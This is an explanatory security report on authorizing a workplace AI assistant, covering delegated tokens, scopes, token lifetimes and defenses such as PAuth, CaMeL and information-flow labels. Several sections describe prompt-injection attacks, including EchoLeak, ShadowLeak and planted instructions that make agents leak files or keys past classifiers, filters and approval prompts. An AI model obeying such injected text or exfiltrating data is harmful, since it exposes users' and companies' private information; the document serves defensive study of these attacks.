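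Limits, like names, can be lost as a request passes from one agent to the next. If the assistant tells the document agent to read only one contract but gives it a token for every file Maya can open, the limit exists only in the wording of the request, and a hijacked document agent can ignore it. The assistant could instead ask the authorization server for a narrower token, but the server decides what to issue, and the token-exchange standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The limit becomes enforceable when the server issues a token for that one contract and SharePoint rejects requests for anything else.

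Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent restrict a token by itself before passing it on. Later agents can add restrictions but can't remove any. South compares this with token exchange, which requires a request to the authorization server for every reduction in permissions. The request adds delay but keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler. When agents restrict tokens on their own, the company may have no quick way to revoke copies they have already passed on.

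Tallam defines the authority of the last agent in a chain as the intersection of what everyone in the chain may do:

A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Here each C is the set of actions open to one person or agent, and ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set. Suppose Maya can read finance files and create payment requests, her assistant can read files and send mail, and the document agent can read any file in the company. When all three work on a task together, they can only read finance files. In tests of the software that calculates these limits, the limits held in every trial and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents, which would require someone to define each set correctly first.

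Choosing the sets may be harder than calculating their intersection. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that some research systems use a model to select an agent's initial scopes. Cryptography can stop later agents from widening those scopes, but it can't show that the model chose well. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. It proposes rechecking the delegation and its conditions at every request.

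### When an agent answers in a shared channel

Delegation ties the agent to one user's permissions, but several people may read its answer. South gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a group chat. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives a Slack example in which a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent searches with the CFO's permissions, finds executive salary schedules as well as the budget, and posts an answer that includes the chief executive's salary.

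No one has attacked the agent, and every permission check has worked. The finance chief is allowed to read the salary files, and the agent is allowed to post in the channel. But no system has checked whether the analyst is allowed to read what the agent posted. A delegated token would correctly identify both the finance chief and the agent, but it would not keep the salary out of the channel.

The remedy is to limit the search to files that every reader of the channel may open. Suppose the channel has three members:

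- The finance chief can open the salary schedule, the budget summary and the supplier contracts.
- Maya can open the budget summary and the supplier contracts.
- The analyst can open only the budget summary.

The intersection of their permissions contains only the budget summary, so the agent may use only that file in its answer. Kolhe recommends calculating the intersection before the agent retrieves anything. If the salary schedule never reaches the model, the model can't reveal it in a paraphrase that a filter might miss.

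This requires one component that knows every reader's permissions in every connected system and another that issues a credential covering only the files they can all access. The permissions also have to be correct. If someone mistakenly shared the salary schedule with the whole company, the intersection will include it. Kolhe, who leads product strategy for Okta's AI agent business, writes that such a system can do the calculation in milliseconds but gives no measurements. South is more cautious, noting that no standard method exists and that every implementation adds complexity.

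The agent also becomes less useful as the channel grows, because each new reader can shrink the intersection of permissions but never expand it. Adding one guest from a supplier could leave the agent with almost nothing to search. The calculation covers only the people in the channel when the agent answers, so someone who joins next month may be able to scroll back and read the answer.

Persistent memory can bypass the check. If the agent saved the chief executive's salary during a private session with the finance chief, it can repeat the figure in the channel without opening a file. The same restriction therefore has to apply to memories. A company that can't build these controls could have the agent send its answer privately to the person who asked, using that person's permissions, and post in the channel only what every member may read.

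### Why a hijacked agent still passes the checks

Kolhe's article belongs to a series that treats identity security as AI security, which is accurate for some attacks. The article describes a flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform, disclosed in October 2025, that let an attacker impersonate a person using only their email address and run agents with that person's full privileges. Proper authentication would have prevented this impersonation.

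Suppose the supplier's email hijacks Maya's assistant. The assistant uses the delegated token shown earlier to collect her department's invoices and includes them in its reply to the supplier. As with the weather joke in Slack, the token passes every check. The invoice API's log accurately records that the assistant acted for Maya, but it can't show that she never asked for this. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Sender-bound tokens, which work only for the holder of a particular key, don't prevent this attack because the hijacked assistant can still use its own key.

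Delegation does reduce the damage. The hijacked assistant can no longer read other departments' invoices, which it could do with the shared account. The log shows that the assistant, not Maya, made the request, and an administrator can block the assistant without locking her out.

Identity specialists reply that they can limit what a hijacked agent achieves even if they never detect the hijacking. In Tallam's design, a planted instruction fails if it requires authority that the agent's chain lacks, however persuasive the text is. Ibrahim and Li also prefer fixed access rules to prompt instructions, which they consider unreliable once an agent has powerful tools. Stevens applies the idea to email by allowing the agent only to propose a message. After an employee approves it, a separate backend service obtains a token from that employee's sign-in and sends the message. A hijacked agent could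 still write a harmful draft, but it has no token to send it.

This is a strong reply when the attacker wants something that the agent's normal work doesn't require, but a weaker one when the harmful action and the useful one need the same permission. Maya wants the assistant to read invoices and answer the supplier, so removing either ability would also stop her work. Zhou and Zhang separate permission to read a document from permission to send it to someone else, and Tallam would let a company forbid outside messages after an agent has read confidential material. Both measures require knowing what the data is and where it is going, not just who the agent is and whom it represents.

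South warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without reading. The backend service also becomes a valuable target. In Stevens's design, whoever controls it can access the company's own servers as any recently active employee.

### Choices for Maya's four systems

For SharePoint, the company should use on-behalf-of delegation, so that a search returns only files Maya could open herself. IT has already consented for all staff, so it should make sure each employee's requests run with that employee's own token and that the logs identify both the assistant and the user.

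The assistant can keep reading Maya's Gmail with her delegated permission, but it should lose `gmail.send`. A separate service that the model doesn't control can hold that permission and send each email after Maya has seen the recipient, text and any attachments and approved it. Approving every email seems acceptable for supplier correspondence but would soon become tiresome for routine meeting replies.

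In Slack, the assistant should have its own identity and use a bot token instead of Maya's user token, so that it no longer posts as her. In a shared channel, it should use only material that every member is allowed to open, and it should send answers drawn from Maya's other files directly to her. She will no longer be able to search her private Slack conversations through the assistant.

For the invoice API, the company should replace the shared account with delegated tokens from a token exchange. It can do this because it controls the API, but its developers will have to make the API apply Maya's department limits and record the assistant in the log. Until they finish, the assistant should have its own service account that can read invoices but can't create payment requests. The gateway administrator can then cut off the assistant without stopping the two reporting programs.

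## Limit what each token allows and how long it works

Even after the company changes whose authority the assistant uses, the assistant still has more access than any one request needs. To prepare Tuesday's brief, it needed only one supplier's emails, a contract, a Slack thread and a few unpaid invoices. The company can narrow the tokens' scopes, have each system check calls against the task, and shorten the time a stolen token works.

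### Use the narrowest scopes the platforms offer

| System | Original access | Narrower access | Excess that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gmail** | `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.send` | `gmail.readonly`; a separate service holds `gmail.send` | All of Maya's mail, from any sender and any date |
| **Slack** | User token with `search:read`, `chat:write` | Bot token with `channels:history`, `chat:write` | The history of every public channel the bot has joined, and the ability to post anything there |
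| **SharePoint** | `Files.Read.All` | `Sites.Selected`, with read access to the finance site | Every file on that site that Maya can open |
| **Invoice API** | Shared key for invoices and payment requests | Delegated token with `invoices.read` | Her department's invoices from every supplier |

Gmail grants the most access beyond what the assistant needs. The narrower `gmail.metadata` scope is not enough because the assistant has to read what the supplier wrote. Gmail has no scope that grants permission to save drafts without permission to send them, and `gmail.compose` allows both. The assistant should therefore pass its proposed reply to the separate sending service, which shows it to Maya.

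For SharePoint, an administrator has to name each site the application may read. The assistant serves the whole staff, so the list will grow to include other departments' sites, though Maya's own rights still limit what it can read for her on each one. If an administrator adds the site that holds the board papers someone shared with everyone in 2019, the assistant will be able to read them.

Google advises developers to request scopes when a feature first needs them. A calendar scope, for instance, can wait until the user clicks a button to add an event. Employees who never use a feature then never grant its scopes, but a regular user will probably approve most of them eventually. Workspace administrators can also allow access only to client IDs they trust. That would block an unknown application even if a user clicks "Allow All", but it doesn't limit what a trusted application may do.

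Narrower scopes also limit the damage a poisoned memory can do. If the assistant has stored a false preference for copying every brief to an outside address, it can no longer send the copy itself. The address appears on the approval screen, where Maya may notice it.

### Why permission for an operation is wider than permission for a task

Gmail's scope for sending email doesn't limit the recipient or the text, and a scope for payment requests wouldn't limit the recipient or the amount. The company could add a scope for payments up to $500, but if Maya asked for a $100 payment to a supplier, a hijacked assistant could still request $499 for a stranger.

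Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes can't close this gap. Each combination of recipient, amount and date would need its own scope, and some values don't exist when the user gives permission. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry exact values, but users would have to authorize each call separately, and many would turn on automatic approval instead.

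Their alternative is PAuth, short for Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization. The user approves a task written in ordinary language, and each server works out which calls the task requires. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it. The agent's software sends the signed text to both banks' servers.
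2. A language model on each server translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model reads no outside data, such as emails or web pages, so an attacker can't plant instructions there for it to follow.
3. Ordinary software reduces the program to a "slice" for each operation the server offers. Chase's slice permits one transfer to the Citi account, for a quarter of the balance, if the balance exceeds $1,000.
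4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records both the number and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that $1,200 is more than $1,000, calculates a quarter and compares the result and the recipient with the agent's request.
6. If everything matches, Chase makes the transfer. If the agent had asked for $301, or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user whether to allow that exact payment.

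Only the second step depends on a language model's judgment. The other steps are secure even if the agent misbehaves, because it can't forge Citi's signature or change Chase's slice.

### What the AuthBench results support

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which they built from AgentDojo, an existing test environment for attacks on agents. AuthBench combines AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office-work tasks with new shopping tasks that involve both a store and a bank. Of its 100 tasks, 44 need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five.

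For each task, the researchers replayed the correct calls and then issued wrong ones. Some changed a recipient or an amount, some used a tool the task didn't need, and others would have bypassed a condition such as a spending limit. PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls, both in AgentDojo and on separate servers connected to the OpenClaw agent.

PAuth let all 100 legitimate tasks run without interruption when their descriptions gave every detail, but only 71 with the original wording. It had to ask the user for approval on the other 29. One original task, for example, was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in someone else's message. The rewritten version gave her name, her address and the two channels.

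"Blocked" means that the server asked the user, who could still approve the call. The 634 calls came from the researchers' scripts, so the result shows that the checks recognized these deviations, whatever their cause, but not how often attacks would succeed against a working agent. The main translating model was GPT-4.1. Three other models also correctly translated every task they received, but the researchers tested them on only part of the benchmark. Newer models could probably handle more complicated tasks, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would make mistakes on them.

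A larger limitation for Maya is that much of her assistant's output is unpredictable text. PAuth treats anything a language model composes as an unknown value that no actual value can match. If she asks for a reply to the supplier, Gmail can't derive the correct wording from her request, so it would have to show her the message. PAuth therefore suits payments and calendar entries better than correspondence.

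The agent can avoid some of these interruptions by rewriting a vague task before the user signs it. It might replace "the supplier's usual address" with an actual address and highlight the change. But an agent with a poisoned memory could fill in the attacker's address, and once Maya signed the text, every server would treat that address as her choice. PAuth depends on users reviewing each task carefully, and Maya's review would be the only protection here.

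Signed envelopes show where a value came from, but not whether it is correct. If Maya asks for a payment that matches the supplier's latest invoice, and the supplier has inflated that invoice, the payment will pass every check. PAuth also doesn't separate sessions, so unless the server does, an agent could repeat an approved call in a different session.

Adopting PAuth also has drawbacks. Every connected server receives the text of the task, so Slack could receive details of a payment dispute that Maya mentioned in a request for Gmail. Each server must also run its own translation, which costs an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model. Maya's company could add PAuth to its invoice API, but it can't change Gmail. For outside services, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and checks each call before forwarding it. The protection would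 then depend on the proxy's security.

### Check new resources before the agent uses them

An agent can also gain access in the middle of a task. Suppose Maya lets her assistant spend $20 on a service that converts scanned contracts into text. The assistant opens an account and receives an API key, but the key can also delete every document the company has stored with that service. Maya approved the purchase and the price was correct, but that doesn't mean the assistant should be able to use the key.

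*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a separate authorization decision when an agent acquires a new key. A broker, software between the agent and the provider, first quarantines the key. Another component reads the provider's records to find out what the key allows. The broker then checks whether those permissions, combined with everything else the agent has acquired, fit the limits of the task. If they do, the agent receives a handle, a reference it can use only through the broker, and never sees the key itself. The broker also checks each later use.

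A spending limit can't replace these checks, because it wouldn't stop an agent from opening four free accounts when the task allowed only one. If the agent buys a service and gets a refund, the credential may still work, so the design keeps counting it against the agent's limits.

In the researchers' tests, the rules accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. When they connected the design to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorized start. The researchers had defined these cases in advance. Their safety proofs assume that every new resource and every use of it passes through the broker, but an agent with an ordinary web browser could open an account outside the broker. The broker also needs reliable records of what a credential can do, and if a provider doesn't supply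 them, the credential stays in quarantine.

### How long tokens last on each platform

In the IETF draft *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, Watson (2026) notes that OAuth 2.0 has no rule on when refresh tokens expire. Each platform sets its own limits.

| | Google | Microsoft | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access token** | Usually 1 hour | About 1 hour by default | No expiry, or 12 hours with rotation |
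| **Refresh token** | No fixed end for most applications; 7 days for many external applications still in testing | 90 days, or 24 hours for applications that run entirely in a browser page | Exists only with rotation; each one works once |
| **Inactivity** | Ends after 6 months without use | Ends after 90 days without renewal | Without rotation, an unused access token keeps working |
| **Rotation** | Application normally reuses the same refresh token | Each use produces a new one, but the old one still works | Optional; each use produces a new one and ends the old one after a short grace period |
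| **Password reset** | Ends tokens that include Gmail scopes, with a few exceptions | Depends on who resets the password and where | Can sign members out; assume that app tokens still work |
| **Account suspension** | User loses Gmail and Drive; grants return if the account does | Administrator can block sign-ins and revoke refresh tokens | Deactivation revokes the member's tokens; bots can stay active |

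Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a software vendor's summary of Google's documentation, describes Google's six-month inactivity limit. An assistant that checks Maya's mail every day will never reach it. Microsoft's 90-day inactivity limit doesn't force her to log in again either, because each use of a refresh token brings a new one. When Microsoft adopted that limit, *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (Simons, 2017) gave the maximum age of refresh tokens as "until-revoked".

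In Slack, an app's access token never expires unless the developer turns on token rotation, according to Slack's *Using token rotation*. A company that buys an assistant should therefore ask the vendor whether it has turned rotation on. Once rotation is on, the vendor can't turn it off.

Suspending a Google account blocks the user, but OAuth grants return when an administrator reactivates the account, according to Nudge Security, which sells software for tracking employees' online accounts. If IT restores Maya's account for an afternoon to recover a file, her assistant may regain access too. Slack revokes a member's API tokens when an administrator deactivates the account, but some bots and incoming webhooks (web addresses that accept messages for a channel) keep working.

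### Do tokens survive a password reset?

Changing a Google password usually ends an application's OAuth access to Gmail, although security advice often states that OAuth tokens keep working after a password change. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password revokes both the access and refresh tokens that applications use to read mail. The rule applies to any token with at least one mail scope, even if it also covers other Google services, but not to a token for Google Drive alone. Scripts built with Google's Apps Script are exempt even if they read mail, and a mail program already connected through the older IMAP protocol can continue until its access token expires.

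With Microsoft, whether a refresh token still works after a password change depends on the kind of application and how the password changes. Maya's assistant is a "confidential client" because it runs on a server and has its own credentials. According to Microsoft, the assistant's refresh token still works if Maya changes her own password or uses the self-service reset page. It stops working if an administrator resets the password in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center, but a reset in the older Azure portal leaves it working.

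Slack administrators can end members' login sessions when they force a password reset, but resetting Maya's password doesn't affect the assistant's bot token.

If Maya clicks a suspicious link and changes all her passwords that afternoon, her Gmail connector will stop and prompt her to reconnect, but her SharePoint and Slack connectors will keep working. She might reasonably conclude from the Gmail prompt that the password changes had cut off every connector.

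### One hour or 12 days

If a thief copies Maya's Gmail access token as soon as Google issues it, the thief can use it for about an hour. In that time, a script can search for bank details and copy thousands of messages, but the thief can't use the token to read email that arrives the next day.

A thief who steals a refresh token and also has the assistant's client credentials can use them to get one short-lived access token after another. If nobody notices the theft for 12 days, the thief has up to 12 days to read every new message, including password-reset links from other services.

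Microsoft's refresh tokens aren't tied to one system, so a thief who steals one issued for SharePoint could use it to get access tokens for any other Microsoft service the same application is allowed to use. If an administrator revokes the refresh token on day 12, the last access token may still work until it expires. Microsoft can end it sooner only if the application receiving the token supports Continuous Access Evaluation, which lets Microsoft tell applications that a user's access has changed.

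On Slack, an access token without rotation works for all 12 days and beyond, so the distinction between short-lived access tokens and longer-lived refresh tokens disappears. With rotation, an access token works for at most 12 hours. If a thief uses a copied refresh token before the assistant does, the assistant's copy soon fails and Maya may have to reconnect. She could easily mistake this for an ordinary glitch, so the vendor should investigate refresh failures instead of just showing a login button. Microsoft leaves old refresh tokens working after use, so a thief and the assistant can both keep renewing access without causing such a failure.

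### Make a stolen token harder to use

Audience restriction limits the damage from one stolen access token, because only one system accepts it. This restriction doesn't limit a hijacked agent, which has a valid token for each system.

Two methods can bind a token to its sender's key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the assistant creates a public and a private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the assistant uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the request's address, method and time. The API checks that the signature matches the key identified in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce a new signature without the private key.

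Mutual TLS makes a similar check when the connection opens. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but here the assistant presents one too and proves it holds the matching private key. The API then checks that the token belongs to that certificate. Mutual TLS requires the company to issue and renew certificates, while DPoP works over ordinary web connections. Neither helps if the thief controls the server where the assistant keeps its key.

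Maya's company can require sender-bound tokens for its own invoice API. For Gmail, Slack and SharePoint, whether it can use them depends on what the platform and the assistant's vendor support. Slack has a simpler restriction that lets an app's developer list the IP addresses that may use the app's tokens. Slack then rejects a stolen token sent from the thief's own computer, though the restriction doesn't cover incoming webhooks.

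### Keep credentials in a vault and ask for approval elsewhere

A token vault is a separate service that stores refresh tokens so the agent doesn't have to. Some vaults give the agent a short-lived access token when it needs one. Others keep the access token too and make the request themselves. A break-in at the agent's server then yields no reusable credentials, but the vault becomes a more valuable target than the server.

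A vault that carries out any request the agent sends doesn't protect against hijacking. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description of one operation. The vault checks that the request matches the description before using the credential. If Maya approves a $100 payment to a supplier, the assistant can't use her approval for a different amount.

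Approval also works better outside the agent's chat window, because a hijacked agent could describe a harmful action there as harmless. With an OpenID standard called CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), the assistant requests permission from the authorization server, which contacts Maya through another channel, such as an app on her phone. The message should show the actual recipient and amount, taken from the request itself. Without those details, she can't tell a good request from a bad one.

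Otsuka and colleagues judge that CIBA can't keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. Maya's company can avoid most of this problem by sending approval requests to her phone only for payment requests and for emails to people she has never written to, and letting the agent look things up in the invoice system without asking her.

| Control | Token theft | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|
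| **Narrower scopes** | Limit what the thief can do | Limit what the agent can do |
| **PAuth** | User must approve calls outside a signed task | User must approve calls outside the task |
| **Checks on acquired resources** | Keep new credentials out of the agent's hands | Stop the agent from gaining powers beyond the task's limits |
| **Short-lived access tokens** | Stop a stolen access token when it expires, but not a refresh token | No effect |
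| **Single-use refresh tokens** | Can reveal or cut off a copy | No effect |
| **Audience restriction** | Limits a stolen access token to one system | No effect |
| **DPoP or mutual TLS** | Stops a thief who lacks the key | No effect |
| **Token vault** | Stops theft from the agent's server, but not from the vault | Helps only if the vault checks each operation |
| **Out-of-band approval** | Helps only if the receiving system or vault requires it for each action | Stops actions the user recognizes as wrong |
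| **List of trusted applications** | No effect on tokens stolen from a trusted application | No effect on a trusted agent |
| **Maya changes her own password** | Ends Gmail tokens, but not the assistant's SharePoint or Slack tokens | Interrupts Gmail until she reconnects |

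## Control what can cross from one system to another

Narrower tokens limit what the assistant can do in each system, but an attacker can still exploit the connections between systems. A stranger can email Maya but can't open the company's SharePoint. The assistant can read contracts through its SharePoint connector but can't send them that way. It can also read Maya's inbox and send Gmail messages to anyone, so it could read the stranger's email, fetch a contract and send it out. An administrator who checked only one of the systems would find nothing wrong.

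An agent is exposed when it can access private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

### Count the paths for Maya's assistant

According to the original register, the assistant can read Gmail, Slack, SharePoint and the invoice API. It can send data through three of these by emailing, posting in Slack and creating payment requests, which might include a line of text as well as a recipient. Data from any of the four sources could leave through any of the three destinations, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 paths. Three start and end in the same system, and the other nine cross from one system to another.

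| Data read from | Sent by Gmail | Posted in Slack | Put in a payment request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gmail** | Needed to answer suppliers | Not needed | Not needed |
| **Slack** | Not needed | Needed to answer colleagues in a thread | Not needed |
| **SharePoint** | Needed to quote contract terms | Needed to answer questions about shared files | Not needed |
| **Invoice API** | Needed to tell suppliers what is unpaid | Not needed | Not needed, since Maya can create the request herself |

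Maya needs five paths for her work, and only three cross a boundary. A read-only token for the invoice API closes the whole last column, which includes three unneeded crossings. The other three unneeded crossings are Slack to Gmail, Gmail to Slack, and invoices to Slack. Scopes can't close them because she needs the same connectors for other work. To block them, the company needs a rule based on where the data came from.

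Connecting a fifth system that the assistant can both read from and write to increases the number of paths from 12 to 20, of which 16 lead from one system to another. Paths within one system also carry risk, because the assistant could email one supplier's prices to another.

Data can leave a system through actions that don't look like sending. When a program opens a web page or loads an image, it contacts an outside server, and the address it requests can contain data. A reviewer who lists only email and chat tools will miss these exits, which researchers used in both of the following attacks.

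### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mailboxes, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider with no account at the victim's company could steal this material by sending one email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). The victim only has to use Copilot occasionally, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025).

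The victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link. When the victim later asks Copilot a question on a related topic, Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine company material and follows the email's instructions. Copilot puts private data into the address of an image in its answer, and the victim's browser sends the data out when it tries to load the image. The attack can expose anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and any files or messages Copilot has fetched.

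The attack got past three defenses. Microsoft's injection classifier, a model trained to spot malicious instructions, missed the email because it read like instructions to a human recipient. A filter that removed outside links missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request.

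Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed and fixed another flaw, described in its *CVE 2026 42824*, that let an outsider obtain information through Copilot.

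### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT Deep Research

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends several minutes searching the web and any accounts the user has connected, then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on users who had connected Gmail and allowed web browsing. This attack also began with one email, whose formatting could hide the instructions from a human reader.

The user had to ask Deep Research to go through the mailbox but didn't have to open the email or approve anything. In the demonstration, the agent found an employee's name and address in a message from human resources and opened a URL containing them. The agent could also reach other mail in the inbox. Radware expects the same method to work with other connectors, including SharePoint, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

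In EchoLeak the data left through the victim's browser, but here it left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company couldn't have seen or blocked the request on its network. Radware found no comparable limits on which addresses the agent could open.

ChatGPT refused the researchers' first attempts. They studied its responses and revised the email several times until it worked every time in repeated tests. A real attacker could practice the same way on a personal account.

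Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on September 3. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. Radware names no victims, though a company that lost data this way would have had little chance of noticing.

### Remove a capability or limit destinations

The company can break the combination by removing one of the three capabilities. If the assistant couldn't read email from outside the company, a stranger would have little chance of reaching it, but it also couldn't answer suppliers. If it couldn't send anything, it could still write Maya's brief, and she would send the reply herself.

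An agent can also drop the tools it doesn't need for a given task. In a defense called Tool Filter, a model chooses which tools to keep before the agent reads any outside data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other defenses on AgentDojo, the test environment from which PAuth's benchmark was built. Without a defense, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o, and Tool Filter reduced this to 20. It can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, such as one that sends email when Maya has asked for a reply.

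A list of approved destinations would probably have stopped ShadowLeak, which depended on an unfamiliar web address. EchoLeak got around such a list because an approved service passed the data on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a network-testing command. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak secret keys.

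A destination list also can't protect Maya if the supplier is the attacker, because the supplier's address would be on the list and the assistant could send the supplier a competitor's contract.

### Count the approvals people have to give

Human approval could catch that email if Maya noticed the wrong attachment, which is less likely when she has many requests to approve.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many approvals different agent designs need. An agent using OpenAI's o3-mini needed an average of 48.2 approvals to complete its AgentDojo tasks when it asked before every consequential action. When software tracked where data came from and requested approval only if an action broke a rule, the agent completed just as many tasks with 32.4 approvals, so about a third of the original requests had been unnecessary.

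No attack succeeded in these tests, but the researchers assumed that a human would reject every malicious action and didn't test whether real people would. An approval screen that displays an email the way Maya's mail program does could also leave out the hidden text.

### Why classifiers miss attacks

Classifiers can block known attacks before the model reads them, with no extra work from the user. Ravia explains that classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real attacks are scarce and an attacker can phrase an instruction in countless ways. Radware recommends removing invisible text from email before an agent reads it. This would stop some hidden instructions, but not a visible request that looks ordinary.

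Static tests, which reuse a fixed set of attacks, can make a defense look better than it is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) describes a 2025 study of twelve popular defenses. Attackers who adapted to each defense raised their success rate from nearly zero to over 90%.

### Label the data and check where it goes

Information-flow control labels data by origin and blocks actions that the labels forbid, so it doesn't have to recognize an attack. Costa and colleagues use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have changed it. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

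When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item was, and only people who may read both items may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against two rules:

- **Trusted action:** The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

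A company can require both rules or accept either one. If it accepts either, the agent may send data to someone who isn't on the list of readers, but only when an attacker couldn't have influenced the decision. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies these rules to command-line agents, calls this robust declassification.

Suppose Maya asks the assistant to tell the supplier the notice period in their contract. SharePoint doesn't list the supplier as a reader of the file, so the permitted-flow rule would block the message even though the supplier signed the contract. The trusted-action rule would allow it, because the decision came from Maya. But if the assistant has read the supplier's latest email, its whole context counts as untrusted and both rules would block the message. A simple labeling system would therefore block many of the replies she wants.

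### Keep the planner away from untrusted text

CaMeL avoids this problem with two models, one that plans and one that reads outside text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design. For Maya's request, it would work like this:

1. The planning model reads her request and the tool descriptions, but no email or files. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's last email and the contract, extracts the notice period, drafts a reply and sends it.
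2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email and the contract under variable names, and the planning model never sees their contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the stored text and returns the notice period and the draft.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

If the supplier's email contains a request for a competitor's contract, the planning model never reads it, and the program has no step that fetches the file. The email could still make the quarantined model write a misleading reply. Policies in the fourth step can stop that reply from going to the wrong person, but they can't check whether it is true.

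FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives more freedom to the planner, which plans one step at a time. The planner may open a variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted and restricts what it can do next. It can also get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, such as whether the supplier mentions a late delivery. An attacker might change the answer but can't use it to pass a written instruction to the planner.

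### What these designs cost in completed tasks

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced its policies. Without those checks, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding the text wasn't enough. The protection also prevented the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. Compared with an undefended agent, completion with GPT-4o fell from 75% to 59% on office work, from 70% to 41% on travel, from 98.8% to 52.5% on banking and from 93.3% to 47.6% on Slack.

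Better models can complete some of these tasks. OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other tasks fail by design, including many banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A company that pays bills this way would have to change its process or have someone approve each payment.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks carried out by several agents, and found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL has to write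 its program before it reads any data, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected in a file, as an ordinary agent can.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a security gap when protected agents work together. Suppose Maya's assistant summarizes an email and includes the summary in its instructions to a second agent that sends messages. The second agent treats everything in those instructions as a trusted request, including any command copied from the email into the summary. In one test, a planted instruction caused three CaMeL agents working together to email job applicants' details to an outsider.

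The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. These attacks were not tailored to the defense. The interpreter can also miss some indirect influences on a value, so the implementation may be weaker than the design.

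PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the planner the rules in advance so it can avoid breaking them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text once, instead of approving each action that follows. If a colleague emails Maya a list of ten tasks, she can endorse the list and let the agent complete all ten. But if she misses a malicious line, her endorsement makes that line trusted too.

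| Defense | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
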